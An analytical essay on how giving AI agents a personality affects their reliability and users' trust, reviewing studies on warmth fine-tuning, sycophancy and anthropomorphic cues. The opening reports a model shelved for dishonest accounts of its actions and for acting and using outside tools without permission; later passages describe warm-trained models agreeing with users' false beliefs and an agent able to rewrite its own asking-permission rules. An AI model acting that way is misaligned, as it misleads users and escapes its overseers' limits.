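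In the same month, OpenAI decided that its model GPT-6.1 Astra was too unreliable to release. The model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, and OpenAI confirmed the decision on 28 September 2026 (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about which actions it had taken. It also pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission and at times used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe (Zeff, 2026, *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns*).

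The model was better than its predecessors at finishing hard tasks without help. NPR's *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces pressure* (2026) mentions that it had become more persistent, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against unauthorised behaviour. In the formula, persistence can raise both *b* and *p*. False reports raise *L*, because a backup helps only if the user discovers the deletion before the backup expires.

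Reliability can also fall from one version to the next. OpenAI had described GPT-6 Astra, the model before the cancelled one, as better than the older GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. An OpenClaw user can replace an agent's model but keep its name and personality file. "Cy" would then look and sound much as before, but the user would have granted its access based on a different model's record.

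### Training a model to be warm

Giving an agent a character could change its failure rate, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Makers of chatbots often create a warm personality by training the model, and that training can affect more than the model's tone.

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested this on five models, ranging from a small Llama model to GPT-4o. They asked GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's responses in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style, without changing the meaning or the facts. They then fine-tuned each model (continued its training) on this small set of rewritten conversations. Finally, they asked the original and warm versions the same questions about general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

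The original models gave wrong answers to between 4% and 35% of the questions, depending on the task. Warm training raised the error rate by 8.6 percentage points on medicine, 8.4 on common falsehoods, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The average increase was 7.4 points, well below the 10 to 30 points in the abstract. That is still about 60% more errors relative to each task's original rate.

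The gap widened to 11.9 points when users expressed sadness along with their question. When users stated a wrong belief, such as that London is the capital of France, the warm models' error rate was 11 points higher than the originals'. Researchers call this tendency to agree with users sycophancy. An agent with the same tendency might accept a tired user's mistaken remark that a folder holds only duplicates, and delete the folder.

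To test whether warmth was responsible, Ibrahim and colleagues fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, concise style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models scored about as well as the originals on broad tests of knowledge and mathematics, with one exception among the smaller models, and refused harmful requests as often as before, so a developer who ran only those standard tests would have missed most of the damage.

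Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) dispute this explanation in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*. They rebuilt the data on a larger scale, with 15,870 conversations, and trained three models on it. They also added a neutral control that the original experiment lacked, training the models on the responses without changing their tone. On the test of common falsehoods, the Llama model's accuracy fell from 74% to 65% after both warm and neutral training. The other two models lost at least as much accuracy from neutral training as from warm training. Shi and colleagues conclude that the main cause of the decline is the mismatch between chatty training conversations and short factual questions.

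This weakens the case against warmth but doesn't refute it. The neutral version consisted of ChatGPT's old responses and the warm version of new rewrites, so the two differed in more than tone. Ibrahim's cold models also learned from rewrites of chatty conversations, but they did not get worse.

Another experiment by Shi and colleagues suggests that warmth matters more than their title implies. They made two versions of a smaller training set that matched the tests. One was warm throughout, and the other varied its tone by subject (direct for mathematics, professional for medicine, warm for emotional support). Most of the damage disappeared with both versions. But on a test of whether a model under pressure contradicts its own stated beliefs, all three models scored lower after uniformly warm training than before it, by 23, 9 and 13 points, and lower than the versions trained with varied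 tone. That test has only 125 questions, so the individual figures are rough. Still, honesty under pressure is close to what OpenAI found lacking in GPT-6.1 Astra.

The problem may be agreeableness more than friendliness. *Low-Agreeableness Persona Conditioning for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that generic warmth training made models less safe, while training with a less agreeable persona made them safer, even though their replies scored as warmer than the original model's. A designer might therefore be able to keep the pleasant voice and stop the agent from habitually going along with the user.

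None of these experiments gave a model files to delete or emails to send, so their error rates don't measure how often an agent would make bad deletions. As an illustration, if a warm character raised the rate of bad deletions by the same 60%, failures would rise from 1 in 200 to 1 in 125, and the expected loss from 1.50 to 2.40 euros, which is more than the task is worth. The agent would then deserve less access, though its character might lead users to give it more.

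### Personality as an instruction

OpenClaw users write a personality file rather than train a model, and the evidence on that method is weaker and more mixed. When Ibrahim and colleagues put instructions to be warm in the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before the user's message, accuracy fell less than it did after training, and the drops were less consistent. The largest, of up to 14 points, came when the user stated a false belief.

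Shi and colleagues found that the same warm prompt could improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's. It raised the Llama model's mathematics score from 39% to 65%, perhaps because the long prompt also encouraged it to reason in steps, but halved its medical reasoning score. With GPT-4o-mini, it cut correct answers on general knowledge from 73% to 62%. A prompt specifying warmth only for emotional matters and directness for factual ones avoided most of GPT-4o-mini's losses. So a SOUL.md file that works well with one model may not work with another, and users who switch models have no easy way to tell.

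OpenClaw has changed its template's guidance on when the agent should ask before acting. The earlier version includes the rule "When in doubt, ask before acting externally." It recommends care with emails, tweets and anything public, and boldness with internal actions such as reading and organising. The later version drops the rule about doubt. Under that version, the agent should do everything the user asks and check before taking public or outbound actions that nobody requested.

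The two rules differ when a request is ambiguous, such as "see what Dana thinks" in Wajo's trap. Under the earlier wording, an agent unsure whether this means sending the draft should ask. Under the later wording, an agent that counts the email as requested can send it without asking. The later wording is stricter in group chats, where the agent should speak as itself unless the user has asked it to post on their behalf. Wajo ran OpenClaw as installed and did not vary the template, so its figures don't show how much either wording changes what the agent does.

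Neither version has a rule about asking before deleting a file. The earlier one divides actions into external and internal, while the cost-benefit standard divides them by whether the user can undo them. Reading a calendar and emptying a folder are both internal, but emptying the folder can cost 300 euros. If an agent took "organising" to include deleting old files, the earlier template would encourage it to do so boldly.

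Both versions also invite the agent to revise the file as it learns who it is, and require it to tell the user when it does. The agent may therefore rewrite the file's rule about when to ask permission. A user who skims past the notice could end up with an agent that asks less often than the one they set up.

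## Experiments on human-like cues and trust

Presenting an agent as a character may change how reliable people think it is, whether or not it changes how reliable the agent actually is. Researchers have tested this with cars, simulated advisers and, more recently, chatbots. In most of these experiments, the agent gives advice or information, and participants rate it or decide whether to follow it. They don't risk losing any files. The results are therefore evidence about how human-like cues affect trust, but only weak evidence about what people would allow an agent to do.

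### Whole characters

Waytz, Heafner and Epley put 100 people in a driving simulator for *The Mind in the Machine* (2014). One group drove an ordinary car. A second had a car that could control its own steering and speed, and the experimenter explained its features from a script. A third had the same car with a name (Iris), a female gender and a recorded human voice, which spoke nearly the same script. After about six minutes, participants answered questions about their trust in the car, including how willing they were to give up control to it. On a second course, another vehicle pulled out and hit their car. The researchers recorded the change in each driver's heart rate, and students watched videos of the drivers and rated how startled they looked.

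Cohen's *d* is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual scores. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. People in Iris stayed calmer in the crash than people in the unnamed self-driving car (*d* = 0.68). They also trusted their car more on a measure that combined calmness with the questionnaire (*d* = 0.48). The difference on the questionnaire alone was not statistically significant, meaning chance could fairly easily have produced it.

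The evidence that people trusted Iris more than the unnamed car comes mainly from how calmly they reacted to a collision, which is a doubtful measure of trust. A voice in the cabin may soothe people whatever they think of the car's driving. People in the unnamed self-driving car also reported far more trust than people who did their own driving, but they were no calmer in the crash, as they should have been if calmness measured trust.

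Drivers blamed Iris less for the crash than they blamed the unnamed car (*d* = 0.44). That was reasonable, because the other vehicle had clearly caused the crash. Waytz and colleagues did not stage an accident that was the car's own fault, so their experiment doesn't show whether users would be as forgiving of an agent that deleted the wrong folder. If they were, they would be slow to learn from the mistake.

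Research on robots has found similar results. In 2021, Roesler, Manzey and Onnasch pooled studies of human-like robots, and Reani and colleagues cite meta-analytic evidence from that field as showing that human-likeness has a robust positive effect on trust. Unlike a robot, a personal agent has no body, and usually has at most a name and a small picture.

A much larger experiment with a chatbot found no such effect. In *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 2,400 people in Brazil, Egypt, Germany, India, Japan and the United States chat with GPT-4o about everyday subjects in their own languages. The researchers varied two sets of cues, one for presentation and one for sociability. With human-like presentation, the chatbot had a human emoji and a local first name (Alex in English), wrote informally and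 replied at an uneven speed. With machine-like presentation, it had a robot emoji and gave quick, neutral replies. The more sociable version was warm and empathetic and asked friendly follow-up questions, while the less sociable version kept to a factual tone.

Participants then played a trust game with real incentives. Each chose how many of 100 points to entrust to the chatbot and would gain only if it returned enough of them.

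People who met the most human-like version rated it 0.39 points more human-like, on a five-point scale, than people who met the least human-like one. But the two groups entrusted their versions with practically the same number of points (*d* = 0.002), and the study was large enough to rule out effects of 0.2 or more in either direction. People did, however, exchange more messages with the most human-like version (*d* = 0.25).

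The likely reason is that participants rated the human-like versions no more competent or intelligent than the plain one. Schimmelpfennig and colleagues conclude that human-likeness raises trust only when combined with perceived competence and shared goals. This fits Mayer and colleagues' account, in which goodwill alone isn't enough for trust.

The effect on trust may differ between countries in ways the averages don't show. Brazilians reported more trust in the human-like chatbot, and Japanese participants reported less when only its presentation was human-like. Each version had only about 100 participants per country, so these differences need further study. All four authors did the research at Google, which has a commercial interest in the finding that human-like chatbots don't cause excessive trust. The team has published the conversations, so others can check that part of the data.

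Playing a trust game is more like giving an agent access to files than answering a questionnaire is, because the player gives up something of value and then depends on the chatbot. But the player relies on the chatbot's generosity, while a user who opens a folder to an agent relies largely on its skill. A chat about food also tells the player very little about the chatbot's generosity or skill.

### One cue at a time

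An experiment that varies several human-like cues together can't show a designer which one to remove. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this point about an experiment by Araujo, in which a chatbot with a human name, informal language and a conversational manner seemed more human than a machine-like version. The experiment doesn't show how much of that difference, if any, came from the name.

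Reani and colleagues tested the effect of a name separately from those of a picture and a communication style. They randomly assigned 1,256 people to eight versions of a chatbot that gave investment advice, which combined two names ("David" or "bot#156"), two pictures (a photograph of a person or an image of a computer) and two styles (warm and chatty or distant and procedural). On a seven-point scale of human-likeness, the versions named David scored 3.86 on average and those named bot#156 scored 3.85. With a sample of that size, the true difference is unlikely to be much more than 0.2 points. The photograph added 0.20 points, a borderline result, and the warm, chatty style added 0.29.

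None of these cues, alone or in combination, had a significant effect on trust based on the adviser's competence or warmth. This is the most direct evidence about names, and it suggests that a name by itself has very little effect. But the researchers chose the name, and participants used the chatbot only once. Someone who named a dot Puck and has written to it every day for a month may be more attached to it.

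The paper's model, in which human-likeness raises trust and so lowers perceived risk, rests on comparing people by how human-like they found the chatbot, whichever version they had met. Those who found it more human-like also trusted it more, with a correlation of 0.39 for competence-based trust and 0.59 for warmth-based trust. However, they answered both sets of questions after the same conversation, so someone who liked the advice may have given high marks for everything. In that case, making the chatbot more human-like would not make that person trust it more. People who found the chatbot more human-like also saw slightly more risk in its recommendation overall (a correlation of 0.10), because the direct association between human-likeness and higher perceived risk outweighed the reduction through trust.

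Human-likeness was less strongly associated with trust among people who rated their own financial knowledge highly. An agent's personality might likewise sway people who have used a shell for years less than people who have never typed a command, but a finding about self-rated financial knowledge is weak evidence for that.

Style may matter more than a name or picture because it is what people notice. In another study, Schimmelpfennig and colleagues asked 1,100 people in ten countries what had made a chatbot seem human or not. About 32% mentioned the flow of the conversation, 24% its grasp of their point of view and 22% its speed. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness. The team had instructed the chatbot not to claim human characteristics, such as a body or emotions, but 68% of participants still rated it somewhat or completely human-like. An agent built on a fluent language model may therefore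 seem fairly human even without a character, so adding one may make less difference.

Voice has a clearer effect than the name. In *Believing Anthropomorphism*, Cohn, Pushkarna and colleagues (2024) had 2,165 Americans ask a simulated language model 20 prepared questions about health, medication, careers, travel and cooking. Everyone received the same answers, but some people only read them while others also heard them in a synthetic voice. The answers began with either "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

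People who heard the voice rated the answers as more accurate. They also rated the system as more human-like, though by less than one point on a scale with a maximum of 25. They did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, and they were generally no less likely to say they would check the answers elsewhere. The last of these measures is the closest to reliance, although it records only an intention.

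The word "I" had no overall effect, but with it, people rated answers about medication as more accurate and less risky, and answers about careers as less accurate and more risky. *Humanizing Machines* (2025) cites Cohn's research, among other work, for the claim that "I" and emotive language make a model's output seem more credible and less risky. In this experiment, "I" had that effect only on the medication answers. If the effect is real, it is a concern, because errors about medication can do more harm than errors about subjects such as cooking.

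In *Generational differences in anthropomorphism and trust calibration for large language models*, Cohn, Cooper and colleagues (2026) tested the same cues on 1,530 Americans from four generations. According to the summary on Google Research's website, the voice again raised perceived accuracy, with no sign that its effect depended on age, and "I" again had no general effect. The two papers share a lead author and a design, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between two independent teams would be.

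There is less evidence about roles. According to *Low-rank human-like agents are trusted more and blamed less in human-autonomy teaming*, people teamed with AI agents trust low-ranking human-like agents more. If this carries over to personal agents, users would trust an agent presented as an assistant more than one presented as a chief of staff.

OpenClaw's users write the personality themselves. *From Fixed to Flexible* (Jayasiriwardene, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested something similar by giving 60 people a chatbot with sliders for eight traits, including decency, vibrancy and subservience. Participants could adjust the traits as they talked about a stressful deadline, a nightmare and an uncooperative team. They saw the agent as more human-like and reported greater trust. But everyone had the sliders, so the study can't separate the effect of choosing a personality from the effect of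 spending an hour with the chatbot or getting replies that suited them better.

### Doubt in the first person

First-person wording can also make people more careful. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But…*, asked 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions. Most participants also saw answers attributed to a fictional AI search engine. The answers came from Microsoft's Copilot, and the team chose the questions so that half of the answers were wrong.

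One group saw the answers with no expression of doubt. In a second group, half the answers opened with first-person doubt, such as "I'm not sure, but it seems". In a third, half opened with impersonal doubt, such as "It's not clear, but it seems". A fourth group had no AI, and nearly all of them searched the web.

People agreed with the plain AI 81% of the time and with the AI that expressed doubt in the first person 75% of the time. Their accuracy was 64% with the plain AI and 73% with the doubtful one, close to the 74% of the group without any AI. A separate, exploratory analysis of right and wrong answers shows where the gain came from. Agreeing with an AI's answer is a little like approving an agent's action, so the formulas for sensitivity (*d*′) and criterion (*c*) apply here too.

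| AI's wording | Agreed when the AI was right | Agreed when the AI was wrong | *d*′ | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No doubt | 88.5% | 67.0% | 0.76 | −0.82 |
| Impersonal doubt | 88.7% | 59.9% | 0.96 | −0.73 |
| First-person doubt | 90.2% | 52.2% | 1.24 | −0.67 |

The AI's expressions of doubt mainly made people better at telling right answers from wrong ones, though they also made people slightly less inclined to agree with it. The team placed the doubt at random, so it carried no information about which answers were wrong. It probably helped by prompting people to check. In the first-person group, participants drew on their own web searches for 34% of their answers when the AI expressed doubt and 23% when it didn't. People who saw first-person doubt still agreed with about half of the AI's wrong answers.

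Kim and colleagues' results only partly support their report that first-person doubt has stronger effects than impersonal doubt. Only the first-person version differed significantly from the plain AI in agreement and accuracy, but the two kinds of doubt did not differ significantly from each other on either measure. Agreement also fell further between answers without doubt and answers with it in the impersonal group (85% to 71%) than in the first-person group (80% to 73%).

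First-person doubt did not make the system seem more human-like, so the experiment is evidence about wording more than character. It does show that "I" is not harmful in itself. First-person doubt also has a commercial drawback, because people who saw it were less inclined to use the system again (2.91 on a five-point scale, against 3.25 for the plain version).

Expressions of confidence, by contrast, increase reliance. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on an answer in 4% of cases when it began with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's", 88% with "I'm sure it's" and 100% with "I know it's". These differences are far larger than any that a name or photograph has produced. Instructions in a personality file to be blunt and opinionated could therefore increase reliance by making the agent hedge less, even if it has no name.

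Microsoft, where most of Kim's co-authors work, suggests in its guidance for designers that systems express doubt in the first person to reduce overreliance. It also warns that such measures can backfire and need testing with a product's actual users. A personal agent could say "I'm not sure these are all duplicates" before deleting files. Users might stop noticing the line if it came before every deletion, and an experiment with eight questions is too short to show whether they would.

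### Ratings and behaviour

People don't always follow the agent they rate most highly. *Mobile Health Interventions*, a review of health software, describes an experiment by Lee and Nass in which students saw fictional participants' opinions presented in a text box, beside a stick figure or by a fully animated character. Students rated the animated character the most trustworthy and competent, but they conformed most to the opinions in the text box.

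A picture may produce this kind of gap because it affects people's impressions without helping them judge the advice. *Meaningful Communication but not Superficial Anthropomorphism Facilitates Human-Automation Trust Calibration* compares an automated adviser shown as a realistic humanoid robot with one shown as a camera eye. The theory behind the experiment predicts that people may rate the robot as more trustworthy but will use its advice no more accurately, since they can't tell from its looks when it will be right. As the title indicates, communication, but not superficial human-likeness, helped people calibrate their trust.

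*Trust and interaction design in AI-enabled systems*, a systematic review, covers five studies of human-like qualities, with an average of 197 participants. Four were experiments, and several of these found no effect on trust or found one only under certain conditions. The fifth looked at people who already used a virtual assistant, and those who saw it as more human-like thought it had more integrity. This could be because human-likeness builds trust, because trust makes an assistant seem more human, or because some people rate assistants generously on both.

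People who attribute a mind to an agent may not all trust its advice in the same way. Colombatto, Birch and Fleming (2025), in *The influence of mental state attributions on trust in large language models*, distinguish a capacity for experience, such as emotion and consciousness, from intelligence, such as reasoning and planning. *The Embodied Hijack* summarises their preregistered experiment as finding that people's attributions of mental states predicted trust in a model's advice in ways that diverged from their judgements of its intelligence. So an experiment that asks whether users see a mind in Samantha also needs to ask separately whether they think it has feelings and whether they think it can plan, because only the second belief is about how well it would do a task.

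The table sorts the main experiments by what varied and what the researchers measured. A dash means that the experiment had no such measure.

| What varied | Experiment | Ratings | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name alone | Reani and colleagues | No effect on human-likeness; no significant effect on trust | – |
| Picture alone | Reani and colleagues | Slightly more human-like; no significant effect on trust | – |
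| Voice alone | Cohn and colleagues | Answers seem more accurate; system no more trustworthy | – |
| "I" or "the system" | Cohn and colleagues | Opposite effects for medication and careers | – |
| First-person doubt | Kim and colleagues | Less wish to use the system | Less agreement, chiefly with wrong answers |
| Name, gender and voice together | Waytz and colleagues | No significant effect on reported trust | Calmer in a crash |
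| Name, emoji, tone and warmth together | Schimmelpfennig and colleagues | More human-like; no overall effect on trust | Same sum entrusted; more messages |

### When the advice gets worse

Each experiment in the table kept the agent's reliability the same in every version. That is the right way to test whether a character raises trust, but it can't show whether a character keeps trust from falling when the agent is less reliable.

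Testing whether a character can keep trust above the level that reliability warrants requires changing the reliability during the experiment. In three experiments reported in *Almost Human*, de Visser, Monfort and colleagues (2016) gave people advice from a computer, an avatar or a human, and made the advice gradually worse. Trust in the more human-like agents fell less, and greater uncertainty magnified the difference. Of all the findings on human-like cues, this comes closest to showing that a character can have that effect.

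Losing trust more slowly doesn't necessarily mean trusting too much, however. People may stop trusting a computer too quickly after its first errors, as Lee and See's remarks about expectations of perfection suggest. Suppose advice that was always right is now right two times in three. If the avatar's user expects it to be right 70% of the time and the computer's user expects 40%, the avatar's user has the better calibrated trust. Once the advice is always wrong, though, any remaining willingness to follow it is a mistake.

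Hapsari, Stemler and Pieschl (2024), in *Trust Resilience in Pedagogical Agents*, tried to replicate the result with 60 people who guessed the meanings of 96 foreign words. Four agents, presented as a human, a robot, a smart speaker and a computer, advised each person. The agents' recommendations were 100% correct at first, then 67.5%, 50% and finally 0%. On every trial, participants guessed alone, saw the recommendation, rated their trust and made a final choice. Trust fell differently for different agents, but the team found little evidence that trust in any of them was resilient.

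The sample of sixty people was small, but each person interacted with all four agents, which makes the comparison more sensitive. The task was also different, since a learner who sees a wrong translation loses very little. So far, one set of experiments supports the idea that a character slows the loss of trust, and a replication failed to support it.

*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* reports two experiments that simulated life-or-death decisions under uncertainty. The AI agents introduced themselves as fallible and then gave random recommendations, which deserved no trust. Participants still often changed their minds when an agent disagreed with them. In the second experiment, human-like social behaviour increased trust modestly, and a human-like body made little difference.

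The experiment used worthless recommendations, so any extra trust in them was excessive. This makes the result more relevant than most of the others to whether human-like cues cause too much trust. But people generally deferred to the agents a lot, and the character increased this only modestly, so removing the social behaviour would have left most of the excess trust in place.

Human-like cues can also make users react worse to a failure. *Humanizing Machines* cites studies in which the cues raised users' expectations, so that a single failure made them angrier and less satisfied. This is compatible with the finding that the cues slow the loss of trust, since a user may be furious with an agent and still expect it to do better next time.

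An agent's behaviour after an error may affect trust more than its appearance does. When de Visser and colleagues added human-like behaviour to repair trust, the differences between the computer, the avatar and the human largely disappeared. Apologising is one such behaviour, and current language models do it readily whether or not they have a name. A plain agent that apologises for deleting the wrong folder might therefore keep about as much of its user's trust as Samantha would.

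## Experiments on granting access or information to a character

In a few experiments, people decided whether to give a machine something it could misuse, such as entry to a building, use of a friend's laptop or details of their own lives. These decisions resemble granting a permission more closely than trust ratings do. But most of the experiments varied something other than character, such as the machine's stated purpose or its record of mistakes.

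### A robot at a locked door

*Piggybacking Robots* (Booth, Tompkin and colleagues, 2017) tested whether people would take an unidentified robot past a security door. On several evenings in March 2016, students returning to two Harvard dormitories met a small wheeled robot, steered by a hidden operator, outside the locked entrance. It asked in a synthetic male voice, "Hello! Would you let me in?" The students had good reasons to refuse. The robot carried a camera, signs at the doors warned against letting others follow them in, and less than a week earlier every student had received an email about thieves who got in that way.

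Some students met the bare robot, and others met it carrying a transparent box of cookies with the logo of Robot Grub, an invented delivery company. When it carried the cookies, the robot also said, "I am making a delivery." For comparison, the team also placed the bare robot inside the door, where it asked to be let out. In all, 108 people took part in 72 trials.

| Request | Helped by people alone | Helped by groups |
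|---|---|---|
| Bare robot asks to leave | 4 of 10 (40%) | 1 of 1 |
| Bare robot asks to enter | 3 of 16 (19%) | 10 of 14 (71%) |
| Food courier asks to enter | 16 of 21 (76%) | 8 of 10 (80%) |

People on their own let the courier in more often than the bare robot, by 57 percentage points. With so few trials, the true difference could be anywhere from about 30 to 85 points, but even 30 would be a large difference. The comparison between entering and leaving is much less certain. Booth and colleagues conclude that people were as likely to let the robot in as out, because the difference between 19% and 40% was not statistically significant, but samples of 16 and 10 are too small to show that the two rates are equal.

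A courier is a role, so this experiment has something in common with presenting an agent as an employee. But the robot had the same voice and name, Gaia, in both versions, and it gave the name only when asked. The versions differed in branding, cookies and stated purpose. The purpose probably mattered a good deal. Many people who met the bare robot told interviewers that they couldn't tell what it was for, and nobody who met the courier gave that as a reason for their decision.

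A personal agent may also give a reason for its request. "May I open your Pictures folder to look for duplicates?" is easier to approve than a request to open the folder without explanation, whether the agent is called Puck or has no name. Researchers who compared a talkative character with a terse tool might therefore attribute an effect of the explanation to the character.

People on their own let the courier in four times as often as the bare robot, but reported almost the same trust in autonomous systems after meeting either one (3.06 on a five-point scale for the courier and 3.10 for the bare robot). The question was about autonomous systems in general, so they may still have trusted this particular robot more when it carried cookies. Across all versions, people who reported more trust in autonomous systems were more likely to help the robot (a correlation of 0.38).

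In 15 trials, someone mentioned that the robot might be a bomb, and in 13 of these (87%) they helped it anyway, compared with 51% of the other trials. Chance could explain this difference, and the interviews may also have contributed to it. The team asked people who had helped what concerns they'd had, but asked people who had refused why they refused, and the first question is more likely to bring out a fear of bombs. Some people may have thought of the danger only when the interviewer asked. But if even a few had thought of it at the door, a warning in a permission dialogue may not be enough to make users refuse.

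No robot in the experiment had any right to enter, so Booth and colleagues count every admission as overtrust. The experiment therefore cannot distinguish leniency from poor judgement. One group of students tried to check by asking the robot "Do you have swipe?", meaning a card that opens the door, but let it in after it repeated its request. If some robots had carried valid passes, the experiment could have shown whether disguising the robot as a courier made students worse at telling robots with passes from those without, or just more willing to open the door.

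The decision at the door resembles runtime approval because someone busy with something else has a few seconds to say yes or no. Saying yes once can also give lasting access, as with a website login, because the robot is then inside. But the students hadn't chosen the robot or given it a task, and several hundred residents shared the risk, whereas a user who gives an agent access to a home directory bears most of it alone. The robot was also a novelty, and one student let it in only to share the video on Snapchat, so letting it in didn't necessarily show trust. The experiment is better evidence that a plausible purpose can persuade people to grant access than that a personality can.

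### Requests from a faulty robot

The students had no way of knowing how reliable the robot was. In *Would You Trust a (Faulty) Robot?*, Salem, Lakatos and colleagues (2015) let people see how well a robot worked before it asked them for anything unusual. Forty people came, one at a time, to a house that the University of Hertfordshire uses for robot research, supposedly to have lunch with a friend. The friend was out, but the friend's robot was there. It worked properly for some visitors, but for others it carried out their selections incorrectly and sometimes drove in the wrong direction.

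*Towards Safe and Trustworthy Social Robots* (Salem, Lakatos and colleagues, 2015) describes four requests that the robot then made. It asked the visitor to throw away the friend's unopened letters, pour orange juice into a plant and pick up the friend's laptop to look up a recipe. Finally, it gave the visitor the password for the friend's account.

Visitors rated the faulty robot as less trustworthy than the one without faults, but they followed its requests about as often. This suggests that people may go along with an agent even when they know it makes mistakes. However, the experiment was too small to show that faults make no difference to compliance. With about 20 people in each condition, comparing compliance with a single request would reliably detect only a very large difference, such as a fall from 90% to 50%.

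The University of Hertfordshire's *With robot helpers entering our homes in the not-too-distant future* reports that 89.4% of participants followed the robot's instructions. The figure is probably the share of requests followed, since 143 of the 160 requests gives that percentage and no whole number of the 40 participants does. If so, participants refused 17 requests and carried out at least 63 of the 80 that involved the laptop or the password. Booth and colleagues write that nobody breached digital privacy in this experiment. That appears to be a mistake, since Salem and colleagues report that participants followed instructions that would have led to breaches of privacy.

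Salem and colleagues found that what the robot asked for did matter, since people were less willing to comply when they couldn't undo the result. The same caution makes sense under the cost-benefit standard. But anyone can see that orange juice poured into a plant pot can't be recovered, whereas someone who has never used a shell may not know when to be careful, because a command that permanently deletes files can look much like one that moves them to the recycle bin.

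Afterwards, the researchers asked visitors to explain their decisions. Of the 40 visitors, 26 gave answers the team classed as "autopilot", such as having felt obliged to follow instructions. Six expressed regret, and eight mentioned the experiment. One of the eight had thought it best to do as told because it was an experiment. A few brought up Stanley Milgram's research on obedience, in which an experimenter told people to give what they believed were electric shocks. Some visitors may therefore have been obeying the university more than the robot.

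Every visitor met the same robot, so the experiment can't show whether a character gains more access than a plain machine. The visitors also carried out the requests themselves, and any loss fell on an imaginary friend, whereas a user who approves a shell command lets the agent act on the user's own files. The experiment is more relevant to how to measure permissions, because anyone relying on a questionnaire given to the same 40 people would have wrongly expected those who met the faulty robot to be more likely to refuse.

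### Details people give away

Users can also give an agent private information by talking to it. A character might make them more careful, as the "feeling watched" account predicts. Victoria Groom and Ryan Calo explored this possibility in 2011 as an alternative to privacy notices, which few people read. A human-like figure on a web page might make visitors feel observed and therefore disclose less.

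Rodríguez-Priego, van Bavel and Monteleone (2021), in *Nudging online privacy behaviour with anthropomorphic cues*, tested whether a human-like character on a web page affects what people reveal about themselves. The 1,217 participants, from Germany, Italy, Poland and the United Kingdom, thought they were evaluating a search engine. After four compulsory questions, they chose one question to look up from each of three sets. One question in each set would reveal something about the person who answered it, such as the year their bank was founded or the address of their favourite restaurant in the town where they were born. One group used a plain page. A second saw a picture of a woman who looked like a customer service agent, and a third saw the same woman move her head and follow the cursor with her eyes.

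On the plain page, 50% of people chose at least one revealing question, compared with 59% with the still picture and 57% with the moving one. Both differences went against the prediction, but only the one for the still picture was statistically significant. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues suggest that the figure raised trust, and that the moving eyes also made people feel watched, which cancelled the effect. People reported feeling slightly more observed by the moving figure (3.53 on a seven-point scale, against 3.26). But disclosure differed by only two percentage points between the still and moving pictures, so there is little difference to explain.

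Even the effect of the still picture is doubtful. When the team counted how many revealing questions each person chose, neither picture had a significant effect. The page with the woman also had a link to a privacy policy, which the plain page lacked, and such a link can reassure people who never open it. The paper overstates the result when it describes people who saw the still picture as 1.4 times more likely to disclose, because 1.4 is a ratio of odds. They were about 1.2 times as likely to disclose (59% versus 50%).

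Users' willingness to disclose information may depend more on whether they think a person is behind the character than on whether it has a face. Rodríguez-Priego and colleagues cite an experiment by Lucas and others in which people were more willing to disclose health information to a virtual human when they thought it was automated than when they thought a person was operating it, perhaps because they feared that person's judgment. A plush creature such as a dot seems friendly without suggesting that a human is reading, so it might encourage more openness than a realistic portrait of a customer service agent.

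The people in the search experiment didn't realise they were revealing anything, whereas users who are asked to open a folder are told what the agent will be able to see. The result is therefore better evidence about what users might let slip in conversation with Samantha than about which folders they would open to her.

### An agent that speaks for its user

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Matters*, used a language-model agent and their participants' real personal information. They asked 450 people for personal data, then had an agent write messages on their behalf in a group chat, which was either a weekly meeting at work or a discussion of a family trip. The experiment varied two things, with three versions of each:

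- **Personalisation.** The agent used no personal data, used it without regard to the person's privacy preferences, or used only what the person was willing to share.
- **Autonomy.** The agent asked before every message, asked only when it detected something sensitive, or never asked.

Afterwards, participants answered questions about their privacy concerns, trust and willingness to use the agent. Personalisation that ignored people's preferences raised concern and lowered both trust and willingness. These effects were smaller when the agent asked only about sensitive messages than when it asked about all messages. Zhang and colleagues think this is because selective questions gave people a greater sense of control. People whose agent respected their preferences were about as concerned and as trusting as those whose agent used no personal data, and they were the most willing of any group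 to use the agent.

The experiment did not vary the agent's name, face or personality. The researchers also assigned the level of autonomy, rather than letting participants choose it, and then asked how they felt. A user's sense of control may also be misleading. An agent that asks only about sensitive messages relies on a model to recognise them, and if the model misses one, the agent sends it without asking and the user still feels just as much in control.

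Zhang and colleagues found that personalisation and the rules for asking each affect what users think of an agent, so a fair comparison of characters has to keep both the same.

### A direct test

No published experiment appears to have varied an agent's character and recorded which system permissions people then granted it. Such an experiment would not be especially hard to run.

Participants could work on a cloud computer that the researchers have filled with photographs, letters, invoices and a diary. Salem and colleagues point out that ethics boards are unlikely to approve experiments that put people at real risk, and that participants tend to feel safe in a university study. A bonus that depends on their decisions would give participants something to lose. Each person could start with 5 euros, gain 20 cents for every needed action they approve, and lose 1 euro for every overreaching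 one. The researchers would have to decide in advance which actions deserve approval, at least for this experiment.

Half the participants would see an agent with a name, a picture and a warm manner, and half would see a plain one labelled "file agent". Both agents would make the same requests at the same times, in the same words, including any reasons or expressions of doubt. Otherwise the experiment might measure the effect of an explanation rather than of the character, as the Harvard experiment may have done by giving its courier a delivery to make.

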